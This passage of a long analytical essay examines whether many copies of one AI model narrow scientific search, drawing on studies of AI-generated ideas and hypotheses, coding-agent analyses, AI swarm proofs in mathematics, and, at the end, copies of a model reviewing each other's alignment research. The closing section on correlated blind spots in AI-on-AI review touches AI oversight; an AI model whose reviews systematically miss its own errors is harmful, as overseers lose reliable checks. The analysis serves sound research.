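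A larger experiment in 2026 used five language models and five agent frameworks to generate 219,655 ideas in 12 scientific fields. Agent frameworks are programs that organize how a model searches the literature, criticizes its ideas and revises them. The researchers grouped papers published from 2020 to 2025 into 155 research areas by the earlier work they cited. They gave the agents sets of five papers from an area as a starting point, asked for ideas, and placed the ideas and the human papers on a map of the literature where similar work lies close together.

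The AI ideas were more concentrated than the human papers in the same area. They were also much closer to the five starting papers than later human papers that cited at least one of those five, and they were a poorer match for the direction human research took next. About 90% of the ideas contained a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% contained a new research question. In engineering and the natural sciences, the agents almost always kept the question and changed the technique. They asked new questions considerably more often in sociology and business.

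More elaborate frameworks made little difference. The one framework that couldn't search the literature stayed closest to its starting papers. Searching therefore helped agents move away from those papers, but it didn't bring them much nearer to later human work. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, still explored a narrower region than people did, though it was the only one of the five models whose ideas fell in parts of the map where papers were cited about as much as the human follow-up papers.

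The experiment's estimate of impact deserves less weight than its other results. The AI ideas scored 0.387 on average and the human papers 0.492, a gap of 21%. But the ideas had no citations, so their scores came from the citations of neighboring papers. When the researchers tested this method on human papers, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' real citations. The gap also depends on the averaging method. Taken separately, each framework scored between 0.411 and 0.427, which would make the gap 13 to 16%.

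Both this experiment and Chen and colleagues' compare proposals with finished papers. A project often changes over months of surprising results and arguments with colleagues before its paper is published, while a proposal describes only its starting point. The human authors had also read far more than five or six papers. If researchers had written down an idea after an afternoon with the same abstracts, their ideas might have been closer to the starting papers too. The comparison still matters to a laboratory that wants to know what it would get from each kind of worker. But the copies' ideas would also change if they ran experiments, and neither study let them do so.

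### Hypotheses for a scientist's own puzzle

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, made a better-matched comparison and got a result that goes against the others. They extracted the central puzzle and the authors' hypotheses from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave only the puzzle and its background to 26 models from eight providers, and each model proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

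Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, and their hypotheses for a given paper clustered closely. The other seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between the reasoning models' hypotheses and those of the human authors, and the result held with several embedding models. Model size alone couldn't explain the reasoning models' greater diversity.

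This is the best evidence that newer models produce somewhat less similar ideas than older ones, but it has two gaps. One team wrote each preprint, so the human benchmark doesn't show how much ideas from several independent teams would have varied on the same puzzle. Also, the seven reasoning models were all different, so their ideas may not vary by the same amount as those from seven copies of one model.

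Reasoning had the opposite effect in Parikh's census. When he switched reasoning off in the 25 models that allowed it, 22 gave less conventional answers. His test isolates reasoning better because it compares each model with itself. But naming a tree gives a model little to reason about except which tree is most typical, whereas a scientific puzzle may allow several lines of reasoning that lead to different hypotheses. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by switching reasoning on and off in copies of one model as they work on the same research problem.

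Bao and colleagues measured diversity with embeddings, and separately asked scientists to rate five AI hypotheses about puzzles from their own preprints. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended most on how likely it seemed to be true, and less than half as much on its novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. So even if a group of copies proposes a wide range of ideas, the people who choose among them may narrow that range.

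Having a model choose wouldn't obviously be better. When language models rated hypotheses for novelty, their scores bunched in the upper middle of the scale and agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than those of human authors, with one model averaging 6.67 out of 9 for the AI hypotheses and 4.36 for the human ones. The scientists never rated human hypotheses, so their ratings can't show which group was more novel. Models don't always favor AI work, though, as the judging of the 936 agents' studies showed.

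### The same data, analyzed many times

Much of a researcher's freedom is in choosing how to test an idea. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, analyze whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, a question that dozens of human teams had already studied with the same data. They ran each agent 20 times and compared its analyses with those of 20 human teams. They compared the choices made in each analysis, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to fit, so differences in wording don't affect the results.

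A single run of either agent explored more of the possible choices than a single human team, but repeated runs of the same agent were less diverse as a group than the human teams. Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that there are 30 reasonable ways to analyze the data. Each of 20 agent runs tries the same ten, while each of 20 human teams tries three at random. Each run tries more methods than any team, but together the runs cover only ten methods, while the teams cover about 26.

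Using an agent therefore gives a laboratory more variety than having one person analyze its data, but less than having 20 teams do so. But in what seems to be an earlier version of the paper, Alizadeh and colleagues wrote that Codex matched the diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code substantially exceeded it.

The overlap between two analyses is the number of choices both made, divided by the number that either made. The median overlap was 0.70 between two Codex analyses, compared with about 0.45 between two human analyses or two Claude Code analyses. So copies of one model can be much more alike than copies of another, even when both are leading products doing the same job. The largest set of identical analyses contained 18 for Claude Code, 17 for Codex and three for the human teams. The agents' sets were larger mostly because the agents kept repeating the same robustness checks.

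Every agent plan included a comparison of different sources of immigration data, and none of the human plans did. Claude Code usually put the number of immigrants in a country and the number of new arrivals into the same statistical model, which none of the 342 human analyses had done. An agent's habits can thus add something to a field when it is first used, but much less after repeated use.

The agents used fewer methods, but this didn't narrow or distort their range of results. Their estimates stayed within the human range and varied no more than the human estimates did. In this case at least, using fewer methods did little visible harm, although the human teams' estimates can't be treated as a known right answer to check against.

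### Whether different models help

If copies of one model are too much alike, a laboratory could mix in other models. How much this adds depends on how much the models resemble one another, and the evidence points to a modest gain. The figure of eight models among the 50 most similar answers lies between the one expected from completely distinct models and the roughly 22 that Schaeffer and colleagues calculate for models with no distinguishing features. The models therefore had a good deal in common but were far from interchangeable. In the city-naming game, copies also matched less often when their partner was a different model.

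In practice, mixing different models can fail to add variety. Alizadeh and colleagues pooled the runs of Claude Code and Codex and found that the human teams were still more diverse. The overlap between a Claude Code analysis and a Codex analysis was 0.55, which is higher than the overlap between two Claude Code analyses. Replacing half of the Claude Code runs with Codex runs would probably have reduced variety on this task.

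Models also agree on their second choices. In Parikh's census, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard, and 77% of the fruit answers other than apple were mango. If a laboratory adds a second model because it avoids the first one's favorite answer, a third and a fourth may give the same alternative as the second. The census also found that models from one developer share particular rare answers more often than unrelated models do, which is a reason to choose the second model from another developer. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that ideas about products and services were also strongly similar across providers and leaned heavily toward digital technology. Better prompts made individual ideas rarer, but the ideas as a group remained similar.

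Different models can also miss the same idea. Bao and colleagues looked for null hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect. Such a prediction can be valuable when most of a field expects an effect. Human authors proposed one in 0.8% of the preprints, and each of the 26 models did so much less often. In 90.6% of the preprints where human authors proposed one, none of the models did. Agents that could search the web also rarely proposed one.

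One likely cause is that journals seldom publish negative results, so all the models learned from a literature with few of them. Fine-tuning seems a less likely cause, since base models didn't consistently propose more null hypotheses than the finished models. If the literature is the cause, adding another model trained on it would add few null hypotheses.

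## How diverse human AI research is by comparison

How much variety a laboratory loses by using copies depends on how varied the work of the people they replace would have been. In the large experiment that compared AI ideas with human papers from the same research areas, the AI ideas were more concentrated. But if a thousand people would have crowded onto a few topics anyway, replacing them with a thousand copies that do the same would reduce variety very little.

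### Topics up to 2020

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, collected 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv by August 2020. They used subject labels and vocabulary to identify the papers about AI. A statistical model then sorted words that tend to occur together into more than 550 topics, such as autonomous driving or recommendation systems, and estimated how much of each paper was about each topic.

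They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly the work spreads over topics, and one version of it uses the same sum of squared shares as the effective number of projects. The Rao–Stirling index also takes into account how different the topics are. If $p_i$ is the share of topic $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$, which is large when they rarely appear in the same paper, the index is

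$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}.$$

If every distance were 1, this would equal $1 - 1/N_{\text{eff}}$. The Weitzman measure adds up distances between topics without weighting them by popularity, so a field can score well even if 99% of its members work on neural networks, as long as somebody works on each alternative.

Balance and the Rao–Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. The Weitzman measure mostly grew and levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues got similar results with another topic model, another definition of AI and an equal number of papers from each year, although diversity declined slightly in some of these tests. They call their results broadly consistent with a narrowing, but "plateau" describes most of them better. The plateau is still surprising, because thousands of people joined the field and 60% of the AI papers in the collection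 appeared after 2018.

Papers with at least one company author were less diverse than the rest on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and computer hardware, while universities did more on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning. Company papers also received about twice as many citations on average, so companies' choices may have influenced those of other researchers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) later found the same gap between companies and universities using a different classification of topics.

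However, the narrowest organizations included universities (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon) as well as companies (Google and Microsoft), though the estimates for individual organizations are very uncertain. A leading AI laboratory hires heavily from places like these, so the people it could realistically hire are probably less varied than the field as a whole.

### After large language models

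Those data end two years before ChatGPT. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords through 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025. Their share of papers rose from at most 4% in 2022 to about 19% in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data, increased from 128 to 2,101 over the same period. Not all older subjects shrank; reinforcement learning made up about 6% of papers in both 2017 and 2025.

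Keywords probably understate the change, because a paper can depend on language models without listing them as a keyword. *LLLMs* (2025) used a model to classify whole collections of papers and found that by late 2024, 75% of papers at ACL, the main conference on language processing, were about large language models.

A sudden fashion doesn't have to make a field narrower, since the new subject may have many branches. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tested for narrowing more directly with 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. They drew random pairs of papers from the same discipline and year and compared how often each paper used various scientific terms. If $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the shares of term $t$ in the two papers and $M_t$ is the average of the two shares, the distance between the papers is

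$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t \log_2\frac{P_t}{M_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t \log_2\frac{Q_t}{M_t}}.$$

It is 0 when the papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 when they have no terms in common.

In computer science, the average distance between papers fell almost linearly, by about 0.0019 a year through 2022 and 0.0011 a year afterwards. Physics and mathematics hardly changed. The total fall is only about 0.016, but the average is always close to 1 because two random papers share so few terms. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to researchers gathering around deep learning and generative AI, a trend that began well before 2022.

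Some of the decline in diversity may come from stock phrases and standardized formatting. In medicine and biology, most of an apparent loss of diversity disappeared when the researchers removed stock phrases about licensing and authors' contributions. In computer science, the share of papers that followed a common five-section order rose from 25% to 55% over the decade.

The steady decline from 2015 is in computer science as a whole, whereas Klinger and colleagues found that diversity within AI rose up to 2017. Both can be right, because as AI makes up a larger share of computer science, two random papers in the field become more alike, even if AI itself is becoming more diverse. The rise in AI is harder to reconcile with *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which divides AI research into 150 topics and finds that their shares became more equal until about 2012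 and less equal after that.

By contrast, *Paper Espresso* (2026) reports that the entropy of topics in AI papers stayed around 7.9 bits from May 2023 to March 2026, equivalent to about $2^{7.9} \approx 240$ equally common topics. Yet five broad topics covered more than 56% of the papers, so how diverse the field looks depends on how finely one divides it. Large language models can count as one crowded topic, or as a tool that people use to study hundreds of different questions. If the second description is closer, human researchers have been converging on a method while varying their questions. The AI idea generators tended to do the reverse in engineering and the natural sciences.

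### Datasets, hardware and famous papers

Machine learning researchers usually have to show that a new method beats older ones on a benchmark, a standard dataset with an agreed way of scoring. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied dataset use in 26,691 papers on 133 kinds of task. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a task's papers use every dataset equally and 1 when they all use the same one. The coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for each task's size and age. By 2020 the median was 0.60, about as unequal as incomes in South Africa. Datasets created by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. The trend toward concentration was weaker in language processing, where researchers more often built datasets for their own tasks.

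Shared benchmarks save small groups from collecting their own data and let thousands of people who have never met see which methods work. But a method that needs ten years of development to beat the record will struggle to get published in the meantime. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks suited deep learning, which improves reliably with more data and computing, and so helped to push out support vector machines, Bayesian networks and other approaches after about 2014. Copies of one model would face the same pressure if a laboratory judged them by the same scores.

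An idea also needs machines that can run it. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) used the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had developed many of the main ideas of deep learning by the 1980s, but could apply them on a large scale only in the 2010s, using graphics chips designed for video games. Hooker warned that specialized chips make it more expensive to pursue ideas outside the mainstream. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers, the design behind most language models, could leave rival designs such as text diffusion neglected. This restricts people and copies alike, since an experiment that runs badly on a laboratory's chips is expensive whoever proposes it.

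Growth may also narrow a field. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, of which AI was among the ten largest. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000. Over the same range, the share of new papers that disrupt earlier work, meaning roughly that later papers cite them instead of their predecessors, falls from 49% to 13%.

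Chu and Evans think overloaded readers understand new papers by relating them to famous ones, which encourages authors to stay close to existing work that is well known. They also think new ideas arrive so fast that they compete for attention and none can gain a following. The effect of field size remained after they controlled for time, but they couldn't rule out other explanations. Copies of a model can read much more than people, which might ease the overload, but they can also write much more. The society of 936 agents built very little on its own studies.

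### Scientists who already use AI

Natural scientists have used AI methods for decades, so their papers offer some evidence about what happens when many researchers adopt similar tools. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI, from early machine learning to language models. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

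Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning papers into embeddings and calculating the diameter of the region each batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. The researchers describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics, where people are more likely to repeat each other's work.

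The 4.63% doesn't mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that much. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and scientists who publish three times as much might cover more ground overall even if each batch of their papers covers slightly less. The study can't establish that the tools caused the narrowing. The availability of data seemed to matter most, because AI is easiest to use where there are large datasets, which tend to be in established areas. Most of the papers predate language models, and the study leaves out computer science, so it provides little evidence about how the AI field itself would respond.

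*Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes an analysis of 5,700 confidential grant proposals and 131,000 funded awards from two US agencies. Proposals written with language models tended to be less original and often replicated earlier projects. People who rely on a model may have had less original ideas to begin with, but Alizadeh and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which people who brainstormed with a language model produced less varied ideas than people who worked without one.

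Human researchers become a less independent comparison every year as they use AI models more in their work. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, describe a way of working in which a person chooses the question and agents search the literature, run the experiments and draft the paper. They list convergent thinking among the risks. If everyone in a laboratory asks the same model which earlier papers matter, their ideas will share some origins with those of the model's copies. Papers from before 2023 better show what people come up with by themselves, but the field had different interests then.

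### What copies would inherit

Switching to copies of one AI model loses less diversity if the human field is already narrow, but that narrowness also affects the copies, because they learned about AI research largely from the field's papers. To see how these effects combine, suppose that researchers' errors in judging projects have a total variance of 1, and that a part $f$ of it comes from views the whole field shares. Any two people's errors then have a correlation of $f$. Suppose the AI model absorbs all these shared views and adds its own bias, which accounts for a further part $m$, while the total variance stays at 1. Its copies' errors then have a correlation of $f+m$. As a group grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches $1/f$ for people and $1/(f+m)$ for copies.

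If $m$ is 0.1 and people share very little, with $f = 0.01$, a thousand people are worth 91 independent judges, while a thousand copies are worth only 9. If the field is narrow, with $f = 0.3$, the people are worth 3.3 and the copies 2.5. The laboratory loses much less by switching from people to copies in the second case, mainly because its people had little variety to begin with.

A model might not absorb everything the field shares. Its training data also includes papers on support vector machines, symbolic logic and other subjects that few recent graduates study closely, as well as a good deal of biology and economics. It could therefore suggest neglected methods that none of a laboratory's staff would think of. In this calculation, it would inherit less than $f$, and if its own bias were small enough, its copies could be more independent than the human researchers.

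Less encouragingly, the models neglect null hypotheses, which are already rare in the literature. A model that favors whatever is common in its training data can exaggerate a field's habits. Suppose that 70% of a field's papers use one approach, 20% another and 10% a third. If a model squares these odds, as halving the temperature would, its copies will choose the three approaches about 91%, 7% and 2% of the time, and the effective number of approaches will fall from 1.9 to 1.2.

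Averages can also understate how much human researchers differ. Neural networks were out of fashion for long periods, but a small group kept working on them. That group would barely have affected a measure such as balance, although its work later transformed the field. Klinger and colleagues suggest that smaller universities may now be helping to preserve variety in AI research. If a company replaces graduates of four or five elite universities with copies of one model, the rest of the field may be able to supply most of the variety the company loses. Fewer places will be able to do so if the smaller universities also let the same few models choose their projects.

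## Whether narrow search leads to worse results

Similar ideas are a problem for a laboratory only if they worsen its results. If the first approach every copy thinks of is also the best one, a group that tries little else will finish sooner. Two experiments on research agents suggest that narrow search leads to worse results, but in 2026 large groups of agents running on one model solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics.

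### Agents told to repeat themselves

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, tested agents at Meta on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent wins a medal if it scores well enough against the human entrants. Each agent began with up to five draft ideas. The researchers recorded what type of model each draft planned to train, such as decision trees or an image network, and measured diversity as the entropy

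$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of drafts that planned type $k$. If an agent splits its drafts evenly between two types, $H$ is 1. If it splits them evenly among four, $H$ is 2.

Across 11,000 runs with six language models, agents with more diverse plans won more medals. Much of this correlation could come from comparing strong models with weak ones. The three models that won the most medals used 3.5 types on average in their first five drafts, and the other three used 2.8. A stronger model may both know more methods and write better code, so the variety may not be the cause of the extra medals.

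The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the tasks. Normally they showed the agents their earlier drafts and told them to vary their solutions, proposing a simple idea first and more advanced ones later. In the low-diversity version, they still showed the agents their earlier drafts but told them to propose something similar. The share of tasks on which the agents used at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. Their medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with one agent program and 8.4 with another.

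Audran-Reiss and colleagues conclude that diversity improves performance. Their experiment supports this, but the low-diversity agents were also no longer told to try advanced ideas, and such ideas might win medals whether or not they are varied. These agents were also told to repeat themselves, an instruction no laboratory would give, so the drop in their performance doesn't measure what copies lose through their ordinary similarity.

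### Runs that get stuck

Copies left alone for days also narrow their search. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, studied agents that propose a solution, test it, and use the score to choose the next change. Eight runs on the same programming problem, with the same model and instructions, stopped improving at scores ranging from 68.3 to 100, and a good deal of extra computing didn't close the gaps.

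To see what the runs were doing, the researchers rewrote each program as a description of what it did, so that similar code style wouldn't count as a similar approach. A language model then compared the programs three at a time and judged which of two took an approach more like the third's. The researchers used these judgments to draw a map that placed similar programs close together. On five tasks, the map matched 85% of the judgments held back to test it, compared with 50% for guessing. Each run mostly stayed in one region of the map, which the researchers call an idea basin, and the eight runs settled in five basins.

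So copies can diverge widely by chance. These eight had identical weights and the same brief, yet the effective number of basins was between 3.2 and 4.6, depending on how the runs were spread over the five basins. That is far more variety than models showed when picking a metaphor for time, although the count depends partly on where the researchers drew the boundaries between basins.

Runs also vary more on some tasks than on others. Cai and colleagues gave three small open models logic puzzles of increasing size. Every run succeeded on the easiest puzzles and failed in much the same way on the hardest. Runs varied most when a model scored about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver. Cai and colleagues expect research to stay in this middle range, because people will give better models harder problems.

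Their remedy uses this variation. Four copies start from nothing, and the one with the highest score continues alone. When a third of the budget is used, and again at two-thirds, four new copies each receive the leader's files but none of its conversation, work for a while, and compete to become the next leader. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same computing budget, a single long run averaged 0.47 and the best of four shorter runs averaged 0.54. The new method had the best average on every task except a code-breaking one, where one uninterrupted run did best.

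On 11 of the tasks, the researchers tested each half of the remedy separately. Clearing the conversation raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, branching into several copies raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. Removing the record of how an agent reached its current solution can therefore reduce part of its narrowness without changing its weights. In one run on a shape-packing puzzle, three of the four fresh copies stayed in the same region of solutions and the fourth moved to a new one. That run finished at 93.9, compared with 84.6 for the typical single run. If each fresh copy had an independent one-in-four chance of leaving the region, there would be a 68% chance that at least one of the four would leave.

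These results are evidence against relying on one long run, but they are fairly encouraging for the use of copies, because running more copies of the same model fixed the problem. We can't tell from them how much better a group of people or different models would have done. Any basin that this model never enters would be missing from the map.

### Sixty agents and the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis is that all the relevant ones lie on a single line. By 2020 mathematicians had proved that at least about 41.6% do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased Claude model raised this lower bound to 67.2% in August.

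Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the full hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. He asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents. Of the 45 that looked for ideas, two developed the key ideas for the proof, 13 contributed ideas to those two, and 30 found nothing new. Another 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper.

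The leading copy gave its otherwise identical subagents different assignments. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the record of one important night, when the leading copy listed seven new directions and gave four of them to separate subagents. The seven drew on quite different parts of mathematics, including random functions and additive combinatorics. The leading copy based them on what other subagents had found that night, so each round of work changed what the next one tried. The number of distinct routes the whole effort explored is less clear, since many of the 650 early ideas may have been variations on a few.

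The successful subagent had instructions to study a matrix that can be computed from either the zeros or the primes. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair should produce a negative eigenvalue (one of the numbers that summarize what a matrix does). The number of negative eigenvalues would therefore limit how many zeros could be off the line. Within an hour, the subagent concluded that this number was zero in every range it could compute, so there was nothing to learn from it.

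Ninety minutes later it wrote out an argument that counted positive eigenvalues instead. For a matrix $A$ of this kind with a positive trace, the number of positive eigenvalues is at least

$$\frac{(\operatorname{tr} A)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(A^2)},$$

and the primes are enough to calculate both traces. The bound came to three-quarters of the number of zeros. A zero on the line can account for one positive eigenvalue, but a pair off the line can account for only one between them. If a share $s$ of the zeros is on the line, then $s + (1-s)/2 \geq 3/4$, so $s$ is at least one half. A follow-up run the next morning raised this to about two-thirds.

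The copies' shared judgment nearly led them to reject a correct proof. The subagent that wrote the proof listed ways it could be wrong and put "Too strong to be new" first. The leading copy reacted with "my prior is that it's wrong." Claude had also doubted that it could make progress at all, and Sumner's messages during much of the project, such as "keep going", seem to have helped it get past those doubts. The proof survived because other subagents could check it line by line, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch.

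The swarm also missed a simpler method. In September, Lamzouri's *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) used one to obtain the same bounds, and proved two further estimates that Claude's paper lacks. Lamzouri had the advantage of knowing what was provable. Still, the search was narrower than it needed to be if the aim is to understand the zeros as well as to improve the bounds.

### Ten thousand agents and the equations of fluid flow

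The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how people deliberately varied the search at first and narrowed it later.

OpenAI began with all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and several easier problems. It divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other, and gave the groups different versions of each problem. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes solutions always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. This prevents the agents from all working on one side, even if they share a belief about which answer is likelier.

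Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, moved agents from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution. It encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used its Codex agent to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. This setup resembles the loosely linked subgroups that did best in Fang, Lee and Schilling's simulations.

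One of these groups, with about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, over 4,000 times as many as the zeta result. OpenAI doesn't report how many different approaches the groups tried, so it's unclear whether the 10,000 agents explored thousands of routes or a handful.

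Comparing the agents' work with that of outside researchers gives a little evidence. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been using AI models on the same family of problems. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the agents solved the Euler problem in a totally different way from the pair, but that their Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method after hearing of their progress, which Bubeck denied.

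### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, made with Claude. We can learn less about swarms from it than from the other two results, because he chose much of the approach himself. In his account, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he steered the work toward combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and Claude then far outpaced him. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

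The proof adapts an argument by Stepanov for a version of the hypothesis about polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov finds a polynomial that equals zero several times over at every point he wants to count. If its degree is $d$ and it vanishes $m$ times at each of $N$ points, then $mN \leq d$, so there are at most $d/m$ points, and a larger $m$ gives a tighter limit. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times, so the new proof imitates it with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over numbers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain about $\sqrt{X}$ links long, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. A model's unusual idea can evidently matter, at least when somebody pursues it.

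### What a proof checker changes

Alpöge released his 17-million-line proof before anyone, including him, fully understood it. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

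A check this reliable makes similar attempts much less of a problem. As with the 200 attempts at one theorem, a single success is enough, and the failures waste only computing time. Suppose each of 10,000 attempts has a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a correct proof. About five will succeed, and a proof checker will identify them. If the laboratory instead relies on a reviewer who recognizes every correct result but also approves 1% of the wrong ones, it will get the same five mixed with about 100 mistakes. More attempts would produce more correct results, but about the same share of the approved results would be wrong.

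People need time to review results carefully. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave swarms a subject and access to papers and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and some machine-checked proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in what they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

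Famous successes also lack a comparison group. Nobody gave the Navier–Stokes problem to 10,000 agents running on a mixture of models, which might have solved it with a tenth of the computing or not at all. The proofs do show that a swarm of agents with the same weights can reach results that people had failed to reach for decades.

### Research without a checker

Most questions in AI research have no automatic checker like Lean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 on two such questions, taken from unpublished conference papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing for experiments. Each original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections,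 although the agent had completed all the engineering without help.

The agents had promising ideas at the start. They proposed directions much like those the original authors had taken, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, many of which human reviewers later raised, the agents mostly added caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

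The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared. So these failures can't all be specific to one model's weights, and replacing half of a group of Claude copies with GPT copies might not have fixed them. The society of 936 agents, whose studies did better on rigour than on novelty, may have had a similar weakness.

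AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by two of the study's leaders, reports that their coauthors disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they had locked themselves into a view and couldn't use feedback. An agent that is locked in might recover if a fresh copy took over its files, as happened in Cai and colleagues' experiment. But if the model can't think of a better design, more copies may not help. Cai and colleagues also had an automatic score to choose which fresh copy should continue. A laboratory without one would have to rely on someone's judgment at every branch.

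The study had only two papers graded, the graders knew an AI had written them, and developers have since released stronger models. Each test used a single main agent, so a swarm might have done better. The study is stronger evidence that these agents judged their own progress badly than that copies in general can't do open-ended research.

How much all this matters for AI progress depends on how much of the work has a reliable score. Making a model train faster does, and agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks of that kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to anything that can be definitely tested, including improvements to AI itself. AI as Normal Technology counters that the untestable parts would still hold back the whole. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $k$ times faster,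 the total speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

Making half the work a hundred times faster makes research as a whole only about twice as fast, while doing the same for 95% of the work makes it about 17 times as fast.

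## Whether copies catch each other's errors in alignment research

Alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, includes many questions that no automatic checker can settle, such as whether a new model is safe to release. Laboratories have begun assigning some of this research to copies of their models. The copies write more than people have time to read, so other copies review some of it.

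### What a second reader adds

Suppose an author gets 10% of its results wrong and a reviewer misses 10% of errors. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss any error, 1% of the results will be wrong without anyone noticing. Now suppose the reviewer is a copy of the author and misses 60% of the errors it would have made itself. All of the author's errors are of that kind, so 6% of the results will be wrong without anyone noticing, even if the copy still finds 90% of the errors in other people's work.

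In general,

$$P(\text{undetected error}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{error}),$$

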